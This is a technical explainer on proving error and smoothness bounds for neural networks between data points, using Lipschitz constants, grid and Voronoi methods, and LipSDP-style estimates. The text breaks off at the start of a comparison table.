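# Proving that a neural network behaves smoothly between its training points

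## What it means to be stable between training points

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, and returns numbers as output. Many internal constants, called weights and biases, determine the output for each input. Training adjusts these constants until the outputs are close to the desired ones on a finite set of examples, whose inputs are called the training points. After training, the constants no longer change, and the network is a fixed function f with a value at every possible input, including the infinitely many for which the examples gave no desired output.

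Formal verification of neural networks proves statements about this function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives their general pattern: for any input that meets one condition, the network produces an output that meets another. Such a proof covers every input that meets the first condition, including those nobody has tried, while a test only shows what the network does at the inputs it was run on.

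The function a network computes is separate from the target function, the true relation between inputs and outputs that it should compute. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) notes that this relation may be unknown. People usually know it only at the data points, so they can compute the network's output between training points but usually have no record of what that output should be.

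### A network that fits its data and still misbehaves

Many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each hidden node of a ReLU network multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies ReLU to the sum. These steps make the whole network piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each region.

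Take one input, one output and two training points. The output should be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The ramp network

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

fits both. It gives 0 for negative x, climbs with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1, and gives 1 from there on. Now add a spike to get the bump network:

h(x) = g(x) + 20·[ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

All three new terms are 0 up to x = 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5 only the first is active. It adds 20 to the slope, so the spike reaches a height of 20 × 0.1 = 2 at x = 0.5. The second term then becomes active and changes the spike's slope to −20, which brings the spike back to 0 at x = 0.6. From there the third term is also active, and the slopes cancel (20 − 40 + 20 = 0). The bump network still fits both training points exactly, but at x = 0.5 it outputs 2.5 where the ramp network outputs 0.5, and its slope between 0.4 and 0.5 is 21.

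If an engineer tests both networks between the training points, at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3, both output 1/3 and 2/3, so the tests show no difference between them.

More tests help, but only up to a point. This spike takes up a fifth of the interval, so at least one of ten random tests would hit it about 90% of the time. But the spike can be made narrower. A spike of height H centred at c has the factor H/t in place of 20 and its three kinks at c − t, c and c + t, where t can be as small as you like. With t = 0.0001, a thousand random tests between 0 and 1 would all miss the spike about 80% of the time. For any finite list of tests chosen in advance, there is a spike narrow enough to fit in a gap between them.

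The bump network was contrived rather than trained, but real networks have a related weakness. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out that many of the best networks of the time were highly vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are slight alterations of correctly classified inputs that make the network misclassify them. They argued that, because training uses only finitely many examples, one should require the network to behave smoothly everywhere else, so that small changes to the input do not cause "major spikes" in the output.

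A useful stability guarantee has to specify both an output tolerance δ and an input distance ε. ReLU networks, including the bump network, are continuous, but continuity at a point x₀ means only that for every δ > 0 there is some ε > 0 such that the output changes by at most δ while the input stays within ε of x₀. This definition sets no lower limit on ε. The bump network's output stays within 0.1 of its value at x = 0.45 only if the input moves by no more than about 0.005, and narrowing the spike can make that distance arbitrarily small.

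### Four definitions

MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from the company that makes the MATLAB software, distinguishes four properties. Here, D is the set of allowed inputs, y is the target function and |a − b| is the distance between a and b.

- Local stability at x₀: for every x in D, if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ.
- Global stability: for all x and x′ in D, if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
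- Local robustness at x₀: for every x in D, if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − y(x₀)| ≤ δ.
- Global robustness: for all x and x′ in D, if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − y(x′)| ≤ δ.

The running example shows that a network can be locally stable at its training points with a much smaller δ than it needs for global stability. Let ε = 0.1. At both training points, the bump network is locally stable with δ = 0.1, like the ramp network, because the spike is too far away to affect it. At x₀ = 0.5, the smallest δ that works for the bump network is 2.1. Global stability must hold at every input, so the ramp network is globally stable with δ = 0.1, but the bump network needs δ = 2.1. At this ε, checking local stability only at the training points would miss the spike.

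Only one input can vary in the local property, since x₀ is given, while both can vary in the global property, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues handled this by encoding two copies of the network side by side, one for each input, which makes the global property considerably harder to prove.

MathWorks summarizes robustness as stability plus correctness. A network that outputs 7 for every input is perfectly stable but almost always wrong. Global robustness with tolerance δ implies global stability with tolerance 2δ, because f(x) and f(x′) both lie within δ of the same true value y(x′). If a network is locally stable at x₀ with tolerance δ and its error at x₀ is at most η, then it is locally robust there with tolerance δ + η. Global robustness also requires f(x) to lie within δ of both y(x)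 and y(x′), so these true values can differ by at most 2δ. No network can therefore be globally robust with a small δ if the target function jumps.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Fukuda and colleagues use "global robustness" for what MathWorks calls global stability. Katz and colleagues do too, and they write δ for the distance between inputs and ε for the distance between outputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines a network's "stability" as the largest difference between its output at an input and its output at a perturbed version of that input. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness. "Interpolation stability" is not a settled term either. It is also different from Craig interpolation, a theorem of logic about a formula that stands between two others, which *Neuron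 Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies to networks.

### Labels have to change somewhere

Many networks are classifiers, which compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score as the label. For labels, the natural version of global stability would require any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. Hardly any useful classifier can meet this requirement. If the allowed inputs form a single connected piece, any two of them can be linked by a chain of allowed inputs, each less than ε from the next. Every input in the chain would have the same label, so the classifier would assign one label to everything.

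Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, also conclude that unless the model is degenerate, some points lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, describes an exception in which two classes tie exactly across a whole strip and either label counts as correct there, but adds that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function.

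A change of label therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Suppose the ramp network outputs a score and labels the input "high" when the score exceeds 0.5. Between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, the label changes but the score moves by only 0.02. For this reason, Katz and colleagues and MathWorks both recommend applying the definitions to the scores. The bump network's score would correctly fail a strict test of this kind.

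A global property can still compare labels if it makes an exception near the decision boundary. Leino and colleagues add a "no prediction" output, which the classifier gives in a margin between the classes. Their global property requires that any two inputs within ε of each other either share a label or include at least one without a prediction. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) also relaxes the requirement near decision boundaries, because a global comparison of labels makes little sense there.

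### Slopes, boxes and verifiers

A pair (ε, δ) concerns a single distance. The Lipschitz constant deals with all distances together. It is the smallest number K such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·|x − x′| for all x and x′ in D.

The ramp network has K = 1 and the bump network has K = 21. Once K is known, global stability follows for every ε, with δ = K·ε. Stability for one given (ε, δ) does not limit K, because a network with a tiny but very steep spike can satisfy it and still have an enormous K. K must also cover all pairs x and x′, not just pairs that include a training point. The bump network's output differs from its output at the training point x = 0 by at most 5 times the distance from that point, so checking only those pairs would greatly underestimate K. For large networks, computing K, or even a decent upper limit on it, is a separate problem.

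Proofs also need a precisely stated region, usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. With one input, a box is an interval. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in MathWorks' example have five inputs, so a box there consists of five intervals. If distance means the largest change in any single input, the set of all points within ε of x₀ is a box, so local stability is a property of the network's behavior on a box.

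A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a property and tries to prove the property for every input in the region. It may also find a counterexample, that is, a specific input in the region at which the property fails. Or it may give up. Two words describe how far to trust the result:

- A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved.
- A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

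A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete compute guaranteed limits on the output, which may be wider than necessary. For example, the bump network's output stays below 3, but a verifier that can prove only that it stays below 4 cannot confirm this. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls this the "don't know" state. Some of these verifiers instead report a suspected violation that does not exist. Fukuda and colleagues point out that a simple way to catch these false alarms is to run the network on the suspect inputs and check whether the property fails.

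Testing has the opposite fault. It can approve a false property, which is the error verification is meant to rule out. A test suite used as a verifier declares a property true whenever no sample breaks it. On the bump network, with samples at 1/3 and 2/3, it would approve the false statement that the output never exceeds 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that this kind of search never rejects a true property.

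The field's yearly competition penalizes wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. In the 2026 edition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a task consisted of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points, so one false proof cancelled out fifteen correct results.

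### Three kinds of claim

"The network behaves well between its training points" can mean that the output changes slowly, that it stays in a given range, or that it stays close to the truth. These claims call for different evidence. On the interval from 0 to 1 the running example gives:

| Claim | What one proves | Ramp network | Bump network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output changes slowly | A limit K on the slope | K = 1 | K = 21 |
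| The output stays in a given range | A lower and an upper limit on f(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2.5 |
| The output stays close to the truth | A limit on the error, here if y(x) = x | 0 | 2 |

Stability and the Lipschitz constant both concern how slowly a network's output changes as its input changes. A claim about either compares the network's outputs at two inputs and doesn't involve the target function.

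A range claim is about one input at a time and uses limits chosen beforehand. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes the general form of such safety properties as the condition that if x lies in a set of inputs, then f(x) lies in a set of outputs. A range claim also limits how much the output can change. If the output over a box lies between l and u, no two outputs in that box differ by more than u − l. Conversely, a limit on slope, together with one known output, limits the range of nearby outputs.

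Most users want the network's output to be close to the truth, but examining the network alone cannot establish that. The last row of the table assumes that y(x) = x, which two training points do not prove. If the target function had the same spike at 0.5 as the bump network, the bump network would be exactly right and the smooth ramp network would be wrong by 2 at that point. Albarghouthi considers a full proof of correctness unrealistic for tasks such as recognising cats in images, because nobody can define the task mathematically. A proof about the error between data points therefore needs a further fact about the target function, such as a limit on how fast it can change.

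## From a limit on slope to a limit on error between data points

If the target function can change only so fast, a limit on the network's slope can be turned into a limit on its error between data points. Let K_net be the Lipschitz constant of the network f, and K_target that of the target function y. The data points x₁, …, xₙ are inputs whose true outputs are known from measurement or calculation, whether or not the network was trained on them.

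Take an input x at a distance of at most r from a data point xᵢ. Between xᵢ and x, the network's output changes by at most K_net·r and the true output by at most K_target·r. In the worst case the two move in opposite directions, and both changes add to the error at xᵢ:

|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)| + (K_net + K_target)·r

To prove this, write the error at x as a sum of three differences:

f(x) − y(x) = [f(x) − f(xᵢ)] + [f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)] + [y(xᵢ) − y(x)]

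By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The two Lipschitz constants limit the first and last brackets. The middle bracket is the fit error, which we can compute because we know both values at xᵢ.

The limit covers every allowed input if it uses the largest fit error at any data point and r is the fill distance, the largest distance from any allowed input to its nearest data point. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) applies the same argument to errors in slope instead of errors in value, and notes that the argument is not specific to neural networks.

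The inequality also accounts for narrow spikes that testing misses. A spike of height H that rises over a distance t adds H/t to the slope. If the spike fits between two neighbouring data points, t is no larger than the fill distance r, so K_net·r is at least H. Narrowing the spike raises K_net in proportion, so the bound is never smaller than the spike's height.

The bound can be very loose, though. Suppose y(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, with data points only at 0 and 1, so r = 0.5 and K_target = 1. The bump network's bound is (21 + 1) × 0.5 = 11, but its largest error is 2. The ramp network's bound is 1, but its error is 0 everywhere. A target that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 with a slope of at most 1 has to be y(x) = x, but the inequality doesn't reflect this because it uses only one data point at a time. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025)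 calls a bound based on the nearest training point "trivial", and gets a tighter one by carrying the error through the network layer by layer.

### How many data points a bound needs

Let the target be y(x) = sin(2πx), one full wave between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope is 2π·cos(2πx), so K_target = 2π ≈ 6.28. Suppose that a verifier has established K_net = 7, which is a separate calculation on the network's weights. There are 101 evenly spaced data points, and the fit error is at most 0.01 at each of them. Neighbouring points are 0.01 apart, so r = 0.005 and the error anywhere is at most

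0.01 + (7 + 6.28) × 0.005 ≈ 0.076.

About 87% of this bound comes from the slopes. To prove a bound of 0.02, the slope term has to shrink to 0.01, so r can be at most about 0.00075. That takes 666 points. Adding more points cannot bring the bound below the fit error of 0.01.

Engineers can also start from the error they are willing to accept and solve for the allowed distance to a data point. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this for a network that imitates a controller, which is slow because it solves an optimization problem at every step. The allowed distance is the tolerated error minus the fit error, divided by the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. But the controller's output is only Lipschitz within certain neighbourhoods, and the nearest data point might lie outside the one that contains x. Dense data alone therefore don't prove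 the bound, because some data point must be both close enough to x and in the same neighbourhood.

Suppose the network and the target have five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the constants stay the same. If distance means the largest change in any single input, the grid needs 666 points along each of the five axes, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in total. With ordinary straight-line distance, the middle of a grid cell is √5 times as far from the nearest grid point, so the total rises to about 7 × 10¹⁵. Even a modest physical simulation would be far too slow to run that many times. For data that do not lie on a grid, *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* notes that certifying the fill distance also takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions.

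*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) replaces K_net + K_target with the Lipschitz constant of the error, the difference between the two functions, which can reduce the number of points needed. This constant is never larger than the sum, and it is much smaller when the network rises and falls together with the target. If the two slopes in the sine example never differ by more than 1, the 101 points are enough to prove a bound of 0.015. However, this method requires knowing the target's slope nearly everywhere, not just its maximum.

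### Data points that do not lie on a grid

In scientific computing, networks often serve as surrogates, fast substitutes for slow simulations. The data then come from simulations at randomly chosen inputs, because a grid would have to be planned in advance and could not be extended one point at a time. *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for scientific machine learning using Lipschitz neural networks*, a 2023 talk by Novello, Gauchy and colleagues, derives error bounds for such scattered data, using networks whose design fixes K_net.

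Their first method divides the input space into Voronoi cells. Each data point's cell contains every input that is at least as close to that point as to any other data point. If the farthest input in the cell of xᵢ is a distance rᵢ from xᵢ, the error in that cell is at most |f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)| + (K_net + K_target)·rᵢ. The largest of these limits holds for the whole input space. It can be tighter than a limit based on a single fill distance, because it doesn't combine a large fit error in one place with a large gap somewhere else.

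With two inputs and 10,000 data points, the method's bounds were fairly close to the largest errors found by dense sampling. For the target sin(x)·sin(y), the bound was 0.098 and the largest sampled error was 0.087. Sampling can only underestimate the largest error, so the true maximum lies between these two numbers. For the Holder table, a wavier test function, the bound was 0.53 and the largest sampled error was 0.42.

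The results were much worse for heat diffusion. The network predicts the final temperature at a point on a flat surface from six inputs: the point's two coordinates and four numbers that describe the boundary conditions. Novello and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations on a 32 × 32 mesh, which gave 5.12 million data points. They could use only 20,000 of these, because the time to construct Voronoi cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The computation took more than 3,000 seconds and gave a bound of 84, while the largest error they observed was 0.17.

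Every simulation gives temperatures on the same regular mesh, so only the four boundary numbers are irregularly spaced. They therefore built Voronoi cells for just the 5,000 boundary settings, in four dimensions, and added the mesh directions with Pythagoras' theorem. Adding an axis with p mesh points increases a cell's radius from r to √(r² + 1/(4p²)), and the second mesh axis adds the same amount again under the root. The calculation took 1.72 seconds with all 5.12 million points and lowered the bound to 1.63.

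Their next method doesn't need a mesh. It lays an artificial grid over the input space and, for the centre c of each grid cell, searches for a nearby data point xᵢ. The error at c satisfies

|f(c) − y(c)| ≤ K_target·|c − xᵢ| + |f(c) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)|.

The middle term is the network's actual change between xᵢ and c, found by running the network on both inputs. It is never larger than the worst case, K_net·|c − xᵢ|, and is often much smaller. To cover the rest of the cell, we add (K_net + K_target) times half the cell's diagonal. The search for the nearest data point may be approximate, because the inequality holds for every data point and a more distant one only makes the bound looser.

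On the two-input targets, the artificial grid did no better than the Voronoi cells: 0.107 for the sine function and again 0.53 for the Holder table. For heat diffusion, with 14 cells along each of six axes and therefore 14⁶ ≈ 7.5 million centres, it gave the lowest bounds in the 2023 talk:

| Method | Data points used | Time in seconds | Proved limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voronoi cells | 20,000 | more than 3,000 | 84 |
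| Voronoi cells combined with the mesh | 5,120,000 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Artificial grid | 512,000 | 117 | 1.30 |
| Artificial grid | 5,120,000 | 465 | 1.20 |

Even a limit of 1.20 is seven times the largest observed error and probably too large to be useful. The four boundary numbers lie between 0 and 1. If they are the temperatures of the four edges, the final temperature everywhere on the surface also lies between 0 and 1, so a program that always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The limit is this large partly because there are too few simulations. Even with the best possible spacing of 5,000 points in a four-dimensional unit cube, some input is at least 0.08 away from all of them, and random points leave larger gaps.

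In 2024 the team presented a new version of the work, *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for Lipschitz approximators, application to Scientific ML*, which gives 1.87 instead of 1.63 for the combination of Voronoi cells and mesh. It replaces the fixed grid with a search. For any input x, the error is at most

B(x) = minᵢ [K_target·|x − xᵢ| + |f(x) − y(xᵢ)|],

where the minimum runs over all data points. This compares the network's output at x directly with a true value at xᵢ. A computer can evaluate B wherever it likes, so the remaining task is to find the largest value of B and be certain that nothing larger exists.

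The team used certified deterministic optimistic optimization (C-DOO) for this. The slope of B is at most K_net + K_target, so the value of B at the centre of a cell, plus this limit times half the cell's diagonal, is a ceiling for B throughout the cell. The algorithm repeatedly splits the cell with the highest ceiling and computes ceilings for the parts. It is called optimistic because it always splits the cell where B could be largest. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) develops the theory of such certified searches.

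At every stage, the highest remaining ceiling is a valid limit on the error. Full convergence can take a very long time, but a user can stop whenever the limit is low enough or time runs out. The search spends little time on regions where B is obviously small. But it can't make up for missing data, since even a perfect search only finds the maximum of B, and B is large wherever the nearest data point is far away.

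Novello and colleagues also tried C-DOO on a network that estimates the braking distance of a landing aircraft. It converged quickly, and they considered the bound useful in practice because it was not far from the worst error in the training data. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for a braking-distance problem, using surrogates designed to overestimate the distance.

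### When nobody knows the target's slope

A verifier can compute a limit on K_net from the network's weights, but it often has nothing comparable for K_target. Novello acknowledged in the abstract of the 2023 talk that the target's Lipschitz constant is unknown in most scientific computing applications.

One option is to estimate K_target from the data. Novello and colleagues propose comparing each data point with its nearest neighbours, dividing the difference between their true outputs by the distance between their inputs, and using the largest ratio as the estimate. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, no such ratio can exceed K_target. The estimate can therefore be too low, whereas a guarantee needs a value at least as large as K_target.

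With 101 points on the sine wave, the estimate is 6.279 and the true value is 6.283, so the difference hardly matters. But if the target has the bump network's spike and the only data points are 0 and 1, the only ratio is 1, so the estimate is 1 although K_target is 21. Using that estimate gives the ramp network an error bound of (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 1, which is wrong because its actual error at the spike is 2.

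An engineer cannot detect this from the data. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor makes such a failure less likely, but it does not give a proof. An engineer can also assume that the target has a particular form, such as a Gaussian process (a statistical model of smooth random functions) that passes through the data, and calculate the Lipschitz constant from that. The guarantee then depends on whether the assumption is true.

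It's better to derive K_target from the target's definition, which is easy for some targets. For example, *Strictly Conservative Neural Distance Fields* uses networks to represent the distance from a point to a surface. Moving the point by some amount can't change its distance to the surface by more than that amount, so K_target = 1.

Equations can also provide a limit on slope. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers a model with an infected population and one unknown parameter between 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the observations. By limiting how much a small change in the parameter can grow over 256 time steps, the paper shows that the slope of the loss is at most about 4.93. It then divides the parameter range into 131,072 intervals. The lowest loss the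 optimizer found was 3.09 × 10⁻⁵, and the slope limit proves that no parameter value in the range, including values between grid points, has a loss below 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. The proof needed this very fine grid even for a single parameter.

In some physical problems, no finite K_target exists. In the heat example, suppose again that each boundary number is the temperature of a whole edge. Where two edges at different temperatures meet, the temperature changes from one value to the other within an arbitrarily small distance of the corner, so no finite K_target holds for the whole surface. An estimate from a 32 × 32 mesh would still be finite, because neighbouring mesh points are about 1/32 apart and their temperatures differ by at most 1. A bound based on this estimate might hold at the mesh points but fail close to a corner. A proof would have to exclude the corners or smooth the boundary temperatures.

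The difficulty largely disappears if the target is a program or formula that people can inspect and run at any input. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) describes a training method in which an optimizer searches for the input with the largest error. The guarantee holds only if the optimizer finds the true maximum. According to the paper, this will probably restrict the method to small problems, because global optimization scales poorly with the number of input variables.

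### Second derivatives and the aircraft fuel gauge

An early use of these ideas came from civil aviation, where regulators examine flight software closely and neural networks had a reputation for being unpredictable. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, considered networks that replace large look-up tables. His method measures the error on a uniform grid of test points, then uses the maximum slopes of the network and the function it approximates to limit the error between those points. A patent dating back to a December 1999 filing contains the full procedure (Global Patent Index, 2003).

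A look-up table stores the output at each point of a grid and interpolates between the stored values. Zakrzewski's *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* gives the example of a table whose inputs are three coefficients describing the plane of the fuel's surface in a tank, and whose output is the quantity of fuel. Tables become unwieldy as the number of inputs grows, while a network can stay compact. A table is an ideal target function for verifying a network because its true output is available at every input and its slope is available within each cell.

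Zakrzewski used this extra knowledge to get a tighter bound on the error. Let e = f − y, and suppose that one knows both the error e(xᵢ) and its slope e′(xᵢ) at each data point. Let K′_net and K′_target be limits on how fast the slopes of the two functions can change. At a distance t from xᵢ, the slope of the error can differ from e′(xᵢ) by at most (K′_net + K′_target)·t. Adding this up over the whole distance r gives

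|e(x)| ≤ |e(xᵢ)| + |e′(xᵢ)|·r + ½·(K′_net + K′_target)·r².

In the sine example, K′_target = 4π² ≈ 39.5. Suppose K′_net = 45 and the slopes of the network and the target differ by at most 0.5 at the data points. The bound we can prove from the 101 points is then about 0.014 instead of 0.076, and proving a bound of 0.02 takes 49 points instead of 666. With five inputs and the same constants, and with distance again measured as the largest change in any single input, the grid for a bound of 0.02 would have about 280 million points instead of 130 trillion. That is feasible if each point requires only one run of a small network and one table lookup, but not if each requires a laboratory measurement.

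Zakrzewski's own formula averages over all the corners of a grid cell instead of using only the nearest one. With one input, the limit on slope confines the function's graph to a cone from each end of an interval, so the graph must lie where the two cones overlap. Averaging uses this overlap and so gives a tighter bound than either cone alone.

The second-derivative bound requires smooth functions. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so no finite K′_net exists across a kink. Zakrzewski's examples instead use the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent, which are smooth. The look-up table also has kinks, at the edges of its cells, so he aligned the test grid with the table's cells to keep the table smooth within each cell of the grid. More recently, *Certified Neural Approximations* (2025) has used certified first-order models to bound the error of networks that approximate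 dynamical systems. Engineers can then use the network in place of the system and treat its error as a bounded disturbance.

The patent also covers a harder case, in which the network estimates the fuel quantity from noisy sensor readings such as pressure, temperature and the travel time of ultrasound. A simulation calculates what the sensors would read for each state of the tank. The Lipschitz constant of the simulation and network together is at most the product of their separate constants, and noise of size at most ζ adds no more than K_net·ζ to the error. These limits apply relative to the simulation, and Zakrzewski warns that if the simulation describes the tank wrongly, the network will be wrong too. He suggests widening the noise limits to allow for errors in the simulation, and says that certifying the network may also require certifying the simulation and the physical sensors.

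## Computing how fast a trained network can change

The error bounds above assume that K_net is known. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of certifiable network designs, every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after training. It has to be calculated from the weights. The result can be used in a proof only if it is at least K_net, and the closer it is to K_net, the fewer data points an error bound needs.

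### Multiplying the layers' norms

The cheapest method needs only the weight matrices. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. When a layer receives two different inputs, its weight matrix lengthens the difference between them by at most ‖W‖. The biases cancel out, and ReLU never makes a difference larger, because its slope is 0 or 1. Multiplying the norms of all L layers therefore gives an upper limit:

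K_net ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

In the ramp network, moving x by 1 changes the inputs of the two hidden neurons by (1, 1), a vector of length √2, so the first layer has norm √2. The output layer has weights (1, −1), so its norm is also √2. The product of the norms is 2, but the true constant is 1. The output layer multiplies the length of a change by √2 only when one hidden value rises and the other falls by the same amount. In this network, each hidden value rises or stays constant as x increases. For the bump network, whose output weights are 1, −1, 20, −40 and 20, the product is about 110 and the true constant is 21.

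The bound gets looser as the network gets deeper. The ramp network leaves any number between 0 and 1 unchanged, so a chain of ramp networks, each feeding the next, computes the same function as a single one. The chain's Lipschitz constant stays at 1, but each copy doubles the bound, which reaches 1,024 for ten copies and more than a million for twenty.

Trained networks show the same growth. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a product of about 365 million for a six-layer network that classifies small colour photographs. With that value for K_net, the slope term in an error bound stays below 0.1 only within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a data point.

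### Proving a limit with quadratic constraints

A tighter method has to take into account how the layers fit together. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced one called LipSDP. It compares two arbitrary inputs. Let Δx be the difference between them, Δf the difference between the network's outputs, and Δz and Δa the changes in one neuron's value before and after ReLU. Any line through two points on the graph of ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so Δa lies between 0 and Δz. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

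Δa·(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0

The same inequality holds for the hyperbolic tangent and the logistic function, whose slopes also lie between 0 and 1.

The aim is to prove |Δf|² ≤ ρ·|Δx|² for every pair of inputs, which gives K_net ≤ √ρ. LipSDP gives each neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for values that satisfy

|Δf|² + 2·Σ λᵢ·Δaᵢ·(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≤ ρ·|Δx|²

for all Δx and all Δaᵢ, including combinations that the network can never produce. In the real network every term of the sum is at least 0, so dropping the sum leaves a true statement, which is the one we want. Both sides are quadratic, and the inequality holds for all values exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and with the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, that matrix has the rows (−ρI, W₁ᵀT) and (TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T). Finding the smallest ρ under such a condition is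 a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard solvers can solve to the global minimum.

We can do the ramp network by hand. Let p and q be the changes in ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and set both multipliers to 1. Then

(p − q)² + 2p·(Δx − p) + 2q·(Δx − q) = Δx² − (Δx − p − q)² ≤ Δx²

so ρ = 1 works, and LipSDP finds the true constant where the product of norms gives 2.

On the bump network, the best multipliers give a bound of 41, about twice the true value of 21. The matrix contains the weights but not the biases, so the bound doesn't depend on where the kinks are. With different biases, the three neurons with positive output weights (1, 20 and 20) could switch on first as x increased, and the slope would reach 41. Therefore no method that uses only the weights can prove a bound below 41.

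Fazlyab and colleagues offered three variants. LipSDP-Neuron, described above, uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but looser. It still gives 1 for the ramp network, but about 55 for the bump network. LipSDP-Network adds constraints on pairs of neurons, and they present it in their 2019 paper as the most accurate of the three.

LipSDP-Network is unsound, and the ramp network is enough to show it. For any two neurons i and j, this variant assumes that

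(Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ)·[(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ)] ≥ 0.

Both neurons of the ramp network receive the same change, so Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ = 0 and the assumption becomes −(p − q)² ≥ 0, which forces p = q. But when x goes from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) rises by 1 and ReLU(x − 1) stays at 0. With the false constraint, the program accepts every positive ρ, which would imply that the ramp network's output never changes.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the published counterexamples by keeping T diagonal. Anyone who implements LipSDP from the literature should check that T is diagonal, because *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states the theorem with the full set of multipliers from 2019. The problem also affects some later methods based on LipSDP. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*,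 Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the large matrix condition into smaller ones and added a tunable sparsity parameter. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, consider this method valid only when the parameter is 0.

### Working through the matrix one layer at a time

LipSDP becomes slow as networks grow. Using one multiplier per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues took 5 seconds to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and 735 seconds with 3,000. They bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

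For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani put the cost of LipSDP at the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies the work by 16. Their method, ECLipsE, breaks the matrix condition into one small condition per layer. It starts with the identity matrix M₀ = I. At layer i it chooses the multipliers Λᵢ, looking ahead only to the next layer's weights, and then computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼·Λᵢ·Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ·Λᵢ,

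which carries forward everything the later layers need to know about the earlier ones. The last M and the output weights give the bound. Breaking up the condition loses nothing, but choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can miss the best combination. The cost falls to the order of nm⁴. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small optimization with a formula, at a cost of nm³. On the ramp network ECLipsE gives 1 and ECLipsE-Fast gives √2.

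Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on a laptop, using ReLU networks with four inputs, one output and random weights. Each entry below is the proved limit on K_net, followed by the computing time:

| Method | 20 layers of 100 neurons | 50 layers of 40 neurons | 100 layers of 100 neurons |
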